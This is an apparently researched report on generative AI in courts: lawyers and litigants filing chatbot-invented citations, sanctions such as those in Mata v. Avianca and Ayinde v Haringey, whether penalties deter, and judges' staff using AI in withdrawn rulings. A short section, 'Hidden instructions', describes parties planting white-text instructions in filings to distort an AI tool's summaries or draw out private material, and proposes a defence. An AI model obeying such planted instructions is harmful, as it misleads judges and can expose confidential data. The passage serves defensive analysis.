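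This is hard on litigants in person. Someone who asks a solicitor "what is the weakest part of my case?" can keep the question and the answer secret, but someone who can't afford a solicitor and asks a chatbot may have to hand both to the other side. Better software will not change this, because the problem is who the law protects. Judges who already ask litigants whether they used a chatbot could also warn them of this risk.

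### Hidden instructions

A secure tool does not remove the risk from white text, the hidden instructions that a party can put in a document for AI tools to read. Security terms control where the court's data goes but not what a document contains, and a tool that summarises filings has to read whatever the parties file. Language models receive both the user's request and the document as text, and may mistake part of the document for part of the request.

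The English ban on web access makes it hard for a hidden instruction to get the tool to send a file to an outsider, but the instruction could still distort a summary. A tool that can also search a judge's emails is riskier, since it could include private material in an answer. Courts could reduce the risk by converting each filing to the text visible on the page before any AI tool reads it. Models may also get better at ignoring such instructions, but a party needs to succeed only in its own case.

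### Which reasons will last?

| Reason for caution | Do better tools weaken it? | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| AI invents cases | Yes, and looking up each case catches the rest | English judiciary; New York courts |
| AI's legal analysis is poor | Yes, but gradually | English judiciary; New York courts |
| Typing into AI publishes secrets | Yes, if the tool is secure | English judiciary; New York courts; IRS |
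| Hidden instructions distort the output | Partly | English judiciary |
| Chats with AI may not be privileged | No, this depends on the law | American and English judges |
| Parties cannot answer material they never see | No | Sedona guidelines |
| Judges may cling to the first answer they read | No, and it may get worse | Sedona guidelines |
| Testimony should be the witness's own | No | English and Australian courts |
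| The public expects a person to judge | No | Pennsylvania ethics board |

The risk of sticking with the first answer may grow because people check a tool less when it is usually right. A judge who has seen no mistakes from a chatbot for six months may read its next answer with less suspicion than one who catches an error every day.

Better tools weaken all the reasons behind two pieces of advice: the English judiciary's advice against using AI for legal analysis, and New York's advice against using general-purpose AI for legal research and writing. They also weaken much of the reason for the English advice against using AI for legal research, which is that judges cannot verify what they find. A tool that links each proposition to a judgment makes much of that checking possible.

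The USPTO dropped its general ban on staff use of generative AI after building its own tool. It kept stricter limits on patent examiners, probably because using AI to draft a refusal raises questions about who is deciding as well as about data.

The English judiciary should not simply delete its sentence on legal analysis, because accountability and judicial independence would still be good reasons for judges to do their own reasoning. It could test the approved tools on questions of English law, with experienced judges answering the same questions and other judges marking all the answers blind. The advice could then give the error rate and the date of the test, so that judges could tell when it was out of date.

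## What happens to lawyers and litigants who break the rules?

When a lawyer cites invented cases, the court can make the lawyer pay the other side's costs, report the lawyer to a regulator or, for the most serious misconduct, start contempt proceedings. Most courts stop well short of contempt. The penalty often depends on what the lawyer did after someone questioned the citations, as it did in the first well-known case.

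### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing it. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine". He asked it to argue the point and then to "show me more cases", and the cases it produced did not exist.

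Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of them, but Mata's lawyers withdrew nothing. When the judge ordered copies of the cases, LoDuca filed extracts that ChatGPT had written, one of which described a claim over a death and then a claim over an overbooked flight. Schwartz did not admit using ChatGPT until 25 May 2023, ten weeks after Avianca's warning.

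Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca*, applied Rule 11, under which anyone who signs a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their case. An invented decision does not count as existing law. Castel had raised the matter without a request from Avianca, so he could penalize the lawyers only if they had acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. He found that LoDuca had done so by signing without any inquiry, and Schwartz by staying silent after he looked for one of the cases and could not find it. If Avianca had asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the paper, after which Castel could have penalized them for an unreasonable filing without finding bad faith.

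The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel thought this was enough to deter them and others, given the bad publicity they had already received. He said that if they had admitted what they had done in March or April, the record "would look quite different".

### Ayinde v Haringey

England's leading judgment covers two cases. In the first, Frederick Ayinde wanted the London Borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not a priority. Sarah Forey, a pupil (trainee) barrister, drafted his claim. She cited five cases that did not exist and wrote that the council had a duty to house him during the review, although the statute says only that it "may". When the council's solicitor pointed out that the cases did not exist, Forey drafted a reply calling the mistakes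 "cosmetic errors" and refusing to explain them, and the Haringey Law Centre sent it.

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the first judge, Ritchie J, ordered the barrister, Forey, and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and sent the case to their regulators.

In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and another company. He did legal research himself with public AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on it without checking it. Of the 45 citations that reached the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge hearing the application.

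Two senior judges heard both cases together in May 2025. In their joint judgment, Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, set out what a court can do to a lawyer who files false material:

- admonish the lawyer in public, which is seldom enough on its own
- make an order for costs, including a "wasted costs" order, under which lawyers pay for the expense that their own improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused
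- strike out the case
- refer the lawyer to a regulator, which will usually be appropriate when a lawyer has cited false cases
- start contempt proceedings, with a maximum of two years in prison, if the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true
- refer the papers to the police, in extremely rare cases, for perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life.

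The consequences depend on factors such as how the false material got into the case, how much of a burden it put on other people, and whether the lawyer immediately gave a full and truthful explanation.

Forey denied using AI to prepare the claim, though in a second statement she said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising. The judges thought she had either put in the fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully, and that either would be contempt. But they did not start contempt proceedings, because the facts were too complicated for a summary hearing, the people who trained her might share the blame, and she was very junior and working beyond her competence. They added that this decision was "not a precedent".

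| Person | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sarah Forey, pupil barrister | £2,000 in costs; referral to the Bar Standards Board; no contempt proceedings |
| Haringey Law Centre | £2,000 in costs |
| Victor Amadigwe, the law centre's solicitor | Referral to the Solicitors Regulation Authority for his inadequate response to the council's letters |
| The law centre's paralegal | Cleared of any fault |
| Abid Hussain, Al-Haroun's solicitor | Referral to the Solicitors Regulation Authority; no contempt |
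| The barrister who advised against Al-Haroun's application | No referral |

Hussain avoided contempt because the judges accepted that he did not know the cases were fake. One was attributed to the judge he cited it to, and nobody trying to deceive her would have cited a decision she knew she had never written. A lawyer who honestly believes the citations without checking them is therefore safe from prison, but can still face a costs order or action by a regulator.

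Sharp was also dissatisfied with the profession's leaders. Guidance on AI had been available since 2023 but had not been enough, so in future hearings of this kind the court will ask what heads of chambers and managing partners have done to make lawyers follow the guidance.

### Litigants in person

Al-Haroun apologised and the judges took no action against him, since the hearing was about the lawyers. Courts can make wasted costs orders only against lawyers, but if litigants in person file false material, a court can dismiss their case, order them to pay ordinary costs or consider contempt proceedings. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025), which Sharp summarises, the appellants relied on an invented Court of Appeal decision that they said had come from their "extensive legal network". The judge decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" against a contempt summons, because he could not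 be sure they knew the decision was fake.

Persisting with fake cases is riskier. In *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2025), a solicitor appealing against being struck off cited 25 cases that did not exist, and left them in after the regulator pointed them out. The High Court struck out his grounds of appeal as an abuse of process.

American courts can sanction litigants who represent themselves under Rule 11, and some did so before *Mata*. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists a Maine case in which the court dismissed a litigant's complaint and awarded legal fees on 14 June 2023, eight days before the *Mata* sanctions. A month earlier, a litigant in Western Australia who cited fictitious cases lost his appeal but received no penalty.

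### How many cases are there?

Charlotin started the database in 2025 because there was little data on how often AI fabrications reached the courts. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

The latest breakdown comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. It downloaded the database on 12 October, when there were 2,184 entries. The United States accounted for 1,492 of them, or 68%. Litigants in person made up 59% of the American entries and lawyers 39%. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there, so the real American share is probably lower.

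Litigants in person make up a larger share of the British figures. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) attributes 64 of its 100 entries to them and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Nearly half of the entries come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people have no lawyer. A narrower count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). They include a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, in which a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented.

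Charlotin's database includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content, and some in which AI use was only alleged. An entry may record a warning or an order asking a lawyer to explain, rather than a penalty. The database misses fabrications that nobody noticed and fake cases that a judge noticed but didn't mention. The total is a minimum for the number of false filings, but it greatly overstates the number of people whom courts have punished. Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered", which is reasonable given that American courts alone handle millions of cases a year.

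### Have the penalties grown?

The largest payments have grown, but the typical one has not. Vaquill found a payment in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median payment was $3,000, less than the one in *Mata*. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* gives $31,100 as the highest American payment until October 2025. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal case, orders of December 2025 and March 2026 brought the total to $110,204.

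Such totals can include the other side's legal fees as well as fines, so a large total may mean only that the fakes took a long time to uncover. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer who had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed his false citations. The judge noted that the New York lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer who used invented citations must pay the provincial regulator $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

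Losing the right to appear in court can cost a lawyer far more than these payments. A Colorado lawyer was suspended for a year and a day as early as November 2023, although he served only 90 days. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, suspended two lawyers from practice before it for six months in *Lnu v. Blanche*. The European Court of Human Rights went further in November 2026 and barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants there for two years (So 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

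Clients also suffer when a court punishes their lawyer. The New York judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute after finding false citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In another case, the judge removed the lawyers on both sides (Amir 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*). An innocent client may then have to pay a new lawyer to learn the case. Fines and referrals to a regulator are fairer because they fall on the person who failed to check.

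### What exactly do courts punish?

False content usually prompts the inquiry. The breach is the failure to check it, and dishonesty or evasion afterwards makes the penalty heavier. Vaquill summarises several American orders in which the lawyer's response mattered.

| Case | Penalty | The lawyer's response |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado (2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, 90 days served | Found the problem before the hearing, kept quiet and falsely blamed an intern |
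| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon (2025–26) | $110,204 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit (2026) | $2,500 | Was not forthcoming and did not accept responsibility |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit (2026) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension | Filed a correction without disclosing the AI use or apologising |

The judges in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* wrote that candour would or might have earned a lighter penalty. Smaller cases fit this pattern. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach over one brief but fined only two, sparing the local lawyer, who had received it at the last minute and still took responsibility. A Florida appeal court fined a lawyer and referred him to the state bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations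 in his filings. The title of Law360 Pulse's report, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*, describes his AI use as unapologetic.

Published orders probably understate the value of owning up, since a lawyer who withdraws a false citation within a day may never appear in one. Owning up is not always enough, though. The Romanian lawyer admitted using AI and not checking the draft properly, but she described the problems as "citation errors". The Strasbourg judges saw a pattern of serious mistakes, many of which she could have found with a quick look at the court's own database. They had also spent a good deal of time checking her work.

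A lawyer who corrects false quotations in a filing must also correct any inaccurate account of the cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. The cases were real, but he removed only the quotation marks and left his inaccurate account of them. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

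Courts rarely, if ever, punish people simply for using AI. Castel wrote that there is nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for help, and Ritchie penalised Forey without being able to decide whether she had used one. The database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, so most of those courts acted without knowing which program had been used.

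Two cases come closer to treating the use of AI as wrong in itself. In April 2023 Brazil's top electoral court fined a lawyer over a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT, but its objection was that outsiders cannot intervene in election cases in that way. In *R v Gibson*, a police officer had asked Copilot for a statement that would make the judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement "in this way", though the judges' main concern was that the statement should come from the victim. According to Bot Mutiny, the officer has since left frontline duty.

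The clearest test case would be a lawyer who ignored a standing order on disclosure but whose citations were all correct. None of these cases fits that description, and such cases may be rare because the other side would have no reason to complain and the judge no reason to suspect anything. *Lnu* may eventually produce one, because the Ninth Circuit ordered the lawyers' firm to certify its filings for two years, and omitting a certificate would be a breach even if every citation was genuine.

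### Do the penalties deter anyone?

The number of recorded cases has risen sharply since *Mata*. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports 149 in early June 2025 and 690 by mid-December. The total has since more than tripled. Among American lawyers, Vaquill counted 4 entries for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October.

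This does not prove that penalties fail, because lawyers and litigants were also using AI much more. Nobody has a good count of that growth. Stanford HAI's article on AI in state courts, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, adds in its full title that proving it "is another matter". The number of recorded cases depends on several things at once:

recorded cases = filings × share drafted with AI × chance that a draft contains something false × chance that the filer misses it × chance that someone notices × chance that the court writes about it

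Penalties mainly affect the chance that the filer misses the mistake. Suppose lawyers use AI for 1,000 briefs in one year, one draft in ten contains an invented case, and lawyers miss half of them. The court receives 50 briefs with invented cases. The next year lawyers use AI for 4,000 briefs, and fear of penalties halves the share they miss, to a quarter. The court then receives 100 such briefs, twice as many as before, even though the penalties worked well.

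The same problem makes the recent decline hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, though Liu and colleagues found that the rate of invented citations rose between mid-2024 and late 2025. Lawyers may also have become more careful, because of the penalties or because it is now widely known that chatbots invent cases.

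Some of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin adds more decisions, which he often finds months later. If the quarterly figures cover every country, about 940 entries date from before 2026, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. He must have added most of the other 250 or so after that, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too.

Judges and opponents have also learned what to look for. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth in cases, and asks why nobody has since found more from 2023 and 2024. But Charlotin can add an old case only if the court commented on it at the time, so if a judge in 2023 took a fake citation for a typing error, there is no decision for him to find.

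Comparing lawyers with litigants in person might help show whether penalties work, since only lawyers have a licence to lose. If penalties worked, the lawyers' share of cases should fall. But that share would also fall if more people without lawyers started using chatbots, and Lee warns that his percentages don't measure how often each group makes mistakes.

The ordinary fine is a weak deterrent. Suppose that checking a brief takes three hours, worth $900 to the lawyer, and that an unchecked AI draft has a one in ten chance of containing a fake case, which someone notices half the time. Even if every lawyer caught had to pay the median fine of $3,000, skipping the check would cost $150 on average, so a lawyer who thought only about money would skip it. The threat of a suspension, or of a public judgment that clients can find, is a much stronger deterrent.

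Fines also cannot deter people who don't know they are taking a risk. Schwartz said he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. That excuse is much weaker now, but many litigants in person could still honestly give it. Lawyers can make a similar mistake without opening a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a November 2026 blog post quoting the Guardian, described a senior crown prosecutor who cited an invented case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search.

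There is some evidence that being caught changes habits. After *Ayinde*, the law centre's solicitor told all his colleagues to check every citation that barristers give them. The firm in *Mata* paid for wider access to federal cases and arranged training on AI. But both did so while facing sanctions, and neither court checked later whether the changes lasted.

Courts could measure deterrence more directly by checking every citation in a random sample of briefs each year. Software can easily find non-existent cases, and a lawyer could read a smaller sample for real cases that the briefs misdescribe. This would show how often false citations appear in filed briefs, including those that opponents don't notice or judges don't write about. To separate the effect of penalties from that of better models, the courts would also need to know how lawyers had prepared the briefs, perhaps through an anonymous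 survey.

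## Do judges and court staff keep to their own rules?

Most American federal judges who answered a survey in December 2025 said they rarely or never used AI at work, and few breaches of courts' AI rules have become public. This is weak evidence that judges keep to the rules, because outsiders seldom learn how a judge prepared a ruling. Most known breaches came to light by accident, for example when a court published an unchecked draft or a judge forgot to delete a chatbot's reply.

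### Two withdrawn rulings

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals, of the federal court in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities case involving CorMedix. Three weeks later the defence lawyers wrote to him about errors in it. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed their complaints in a letter to Neals that October. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, quoted words from decisions that did not contain them, and misstated the outcomes of some cases it cited.

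Judge Henry Wingate, of a federal court in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July 2025 in a case brought by a teachers' federation. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, the order named people who were not parties, misquoted a statute and referred to sworn declarations by people who appeared nowhere in the case. Wingate replaced the order three days later, and in August he described the mistakes as "clerical".

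Both judges confirmed in October, after Grassley had written to them, that their staff had used AI. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, although his chambers did not allow it. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. Both judges said the court had published an early draft by mistake, before the usual reviews. Their letters, dated a day apart, share the phrase "a draft that should have never been docketed" and went through the federal courts' administrative office, so the judges may have had the same help with the wording.

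Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach printed copies of the cited cases to the final version. Checking the printed copies would catch an invented decision but not an invented witness, so the second clerk has to compare the draft with the court file to catch errors like those in the July order.

Neals had already banned generative AI from research and drafting by word of mouth, and he has now put the ban in writing. The ban dismayed supporters of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Judge Dominguez Braswell argues that a "no use" policy is much riskier than a "limited use" one, because people use AI whatever the policy. The intern's conduct supports this argument, since the intern used AI despite the ban. People who know that AI is forbidden also have a good reason to hide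 it from those who would check their work. Neals distinguishes generative AI from research tools with unavoidable AI features, so his clerks still need to know how to check AI output.

### Orders that lawyers draft

A fake case can also get into a ruling when the judge's own staff have not used AI. In many American state courts, judges commonly sign orders prepared by a party's lawyer, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

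In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia reviewed a trial judge's order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The judge had refused to reopen Nimat Shahid's divorce. She had argued that her husband did not try hard enough to find her before giving notice of the divorce by publication. The order appeared to be the work of the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, who had cited both cases in an earlier filing. In her brief on appeal, 11 of the 15 citations were either fake or irrelevant.

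The appeal judges set the order aside, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the law allowed. They did not penalize the trial judge who had issued the order. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing. That would normally have defeated her challenge to the judge's findings, because appeal courts presume that trial judges follow the law, but the fake cases were enough to rebut that presumption.

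A second Georgia case was more serious. In 2026 the state's highest court found "numerous fictitious or misattributed case citations" in a 2025 order refusing a murder defendant a new trial. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports that the court barred an assistant district attorney, Deborah Leslie, from appearing before it for six months and ordered her to take further legal education, including on the proper use of AI. Punishing the lawyer is fair if she supplied the citations, but a judge who signs an order is also responsible for it and can check in a few minutes whether the cases it cites exist.

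### Annulment and discipline outside the United States

In June 2025 Judge Carlos Rogelio Richeri, in Esquel, Argentina, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The judgment contained the phrase "Here is point IV reedited", which looked like a chatbot's reply, according to La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025). On 15 October the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, the local criminal appeal court, annulled the conviction on its own initiative.

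Chubut province allows judges to use AI under a compulsory protocol, and the appeal judges who annulled the judgment compared it with that protocol. CIJur's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), a digest of the ruling, lists due process, human control and the judge's duty to give reasons among the issues. The annulment may not be final, because it later came under review in the Poder Judicial del Chubut's *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*.

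A Spanish provincial judge made the same mistake, leaving questions to ChatGPT in a judgment after uploading the case papers to it. According to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026), the disciplinary officer proposed a 15-day suspension and a €501 fine, arguing that the judge had evaded the duty to judge, while prosecutors wanted the case dropped. ZOL FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia* reports that the disciplinary commission rejected the suspension because in its view the judge had used AI as support.

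A Spanish judge received a €1,000 fine for exposing case data, not for using AI. The OECD's *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence* (2026) recorded the fine in April, although apd.cat still described the case as undecided in mid-May. Uploading the papers would have been just as serious an offence if the judge had then written the whole judgment unaided.

In Colombia, defence lawyers found a draft conviction in the digital case file before the trial had ended. It assessed the evidence, set an 18-year sentence and showed signs of AI use. The Supreme Court upheld the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial, according to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*. A draft written by a clerk would have been almost as worrying, because it too would have assessed the evidence before the defence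 had finished its case.

In England, a lawyer complained that a High Court judge's draft judgment contained inaccuracies that suggested AI use. The judge said he had made mistakes under pressure. The investigating judge found no evidence of AI use, but the Judicial Conduct Investigations Office's *Mr Justice Derek Sweeting* (2026) records a formal warning for delays in two judgments. The office did not say what the investigator had examined, or whether it included earlier drafts or a record of requests to Copilot.

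### What judges say they use AI for

The best figures come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. They drew a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges in the main federal courts below the Supreme Court, keeping the proportions of each type of judge, and 112 (22.3%) replied. The table lists the uses of AI reported by the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks, next to some of the rules. Judges could choose several tasks.

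| Task | Judges using AI for it | What some rule-makers advise |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% | Not recommended in England; extreme caution on novel questions in US federal courts |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | Widely allowed, with checks |
| Drafting papers not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% | Allowed in England and Pennsylvania |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% | Allowed or banned, depending on what "informing" covers |
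| Editing orders, opinions and other case documents | 2.7% | Sedona guidelines allow proofreading |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other case documents | 1.8% | Sedona guidelines allow routine orders |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | Federal guidance cautions against delegating decisions |

American judges' most common use of AI is one that English judges are advised to avoid. This does not mean the American judges are breaking their own rules, since federal guidance leaves most choices to local courts. Many also use specialist products. Westlaw's AI research tools were the most popular, used by 38.4% of judges, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT. One judge wrote that approved tools were "basically nil", so a rule allowing only approved tools would leave some judges with little or nothing to use.

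Only two of the 110 judges said they used AI to make decisions. They may have meant a use that nearly every rule-maker forbids, or something minor, such as choosing a hearing date. Two answers are too few to estimate how common this is across the whole judiciary.

Using AI to research facts is a clearer problem. One judge's chambers use it for background on matters such as controlled substances and investigative techniques. *The Judicious Judge's Guide*, by American judges and a professor, treats researching facts outside the record as generally inappropriate, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge’s Guide to Generative AI and LLMs*. Asking AI how wiretaps generally work may be harmless, but a judge who asks it about a disputed fact relies on an answer the parties never see.

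The survey's margin of error is up to nine percentage points for the whole group, and only six appeal judges replied. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to answer, or judges who use it may have kept quiet, especially as the survey ran only weeks after the Senate published the two judges' letters. Fifteen judges who named an AI tool they used at work also ticked "I don't use AI in my work", and three of them had reported using one weekly. Use has probably grown since the survey.

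The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute interviewed 13 state and federal judges in 10 states whom they had identified as early adopters of AI. All 13 used generative AI, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, but the researchers had selected for that. Even so, most kept to low-risk work such as planning speeches and training events, and a few drafted opinions with AI after deciding the case themselves. Several did not use it for research because checking the results took as long as doing it themselves.

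### Why breaches stay hidden

Judges in England, California and the US federal courts have no general duty to tell the parties that they used AI. Their deliberations are also confidential, so a losing party cannot normally demand to see drafts, clerks' memos or chatbot prompts.

Appeals do not fill this gap. An appeal court looks for errors in the ruling and the record and seldom investigates how the judge worked. In *Shahid*, the appeal judges declined to decide "who (or what)" had put the fake cases into the order, noting that their court cannot hear new evidence or settle disputed facts. If AI drafts a judgment without errors, an appeal will probably never reveal that AI drafted it.

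Judges may not know how their staff use AI. In the federal survey, 39.8% said that others in their chambers used it for legal research, but Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underestimate such use than to overestimate it. Some wrote that they did not know what their staff did. Neals would probably have answered incorrectly in June 2025, because he had banned AI and his intern had not told him about using it.

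Official AI policy also varies between chambers. A fifth of the judges formally prohibited AI, a third permitted it and about a quarter had no official policy. One judge who formally prohibited AI still let clerks use it for legal research in Westlaw, so a formal prohibition does not cover the same uses in every chambers.

No one keeps a full national count either. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told the Senate that it did not systematically track even the cases in which judges had taken action over suspected AI use in court filings. Tracking those cases would be a natural place to start, since a court that misses a lawyer's fake citation may repeat it in a ruling.

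### Judges and lawyers face different remedies

A court that finds invented cases in a brief can strike out the brief, fine the lawyer and report them to a regulator. When a ruling contains invented cases, correcting the ruling and penalising the judge are separate processes.

| Remedy | Does it correct the ruling? | Does it penalise the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge withdraws the ruling | Yes | No |
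| Appeal | Yes, if the error shows in the ruling or the record | No |
| Annulment on the appeal court's own initiative | Yes | No, but an investigation may follow |
| Conduct complaint | No | Possibly; in England, from formal advice to removal |

The US federal courts further limit conduct complaints by letting a chief judge dismiss any that are directly related to the merits of a decision. This protects judges from losing parties who just dislike the result, but a complaint that the judge's reasons were invented can look much the same.

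Grassley objected that a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a junior, but one judge had blamed an intern and the other a law clerk. Neither judge mentioned a penalty for himself. Judge Scott Schlegel, of a Louisiana appeal court, told the ABA Journal that when judges make such mistakes, "it becomes the law". That overstates the effect of a ruling that the judge soon withdraws, but a restraining order can bind people from the day it is issued. Bad publicity is also a penalty. One judge in the survey said they would have to give "serious consideration to resigning" if they published invented citations.

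The usual reply is that judges answer for their work through their published reasons. Anyone can read a judgment and check its citations, and the parties can appeal, while much of a lawyer's work stays private. Public scrutiny worked in the CorMedix and Mississippi cases, where lawyers spotted the errors within weeks. Relying on it also protects judicial independence, because nobody in government needs to inspect a judge's computer.

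But it relies on someone being able to check. Grassley feared that a poor or unrepresented litigant might never have exposed the errors, which is a reasonable fear where one side rarely takes part, as in the Los Angeles debt cases. Reasons are also better evidence that a ruling is right than that the judge made it. The Argentine appeal judges would have objected to a well-written AI draft even if its reasons showed that the ruling was right.

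Courts could make breaches of their AI rules easier to find while protecting judicial independence. Judge Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, and her clerks use AI to look for invented cases before they issue orders, and other courts could make citation checks routine. Chambers could keep a record of AI use that is closed to the parties but open to a judge investigating a complaint. Judges who withdraw a ruling could state publicly what went wrong. The final CorMedix opinion mentions only that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft", so a reader would not learn from it that an intern had used ChatGPT.
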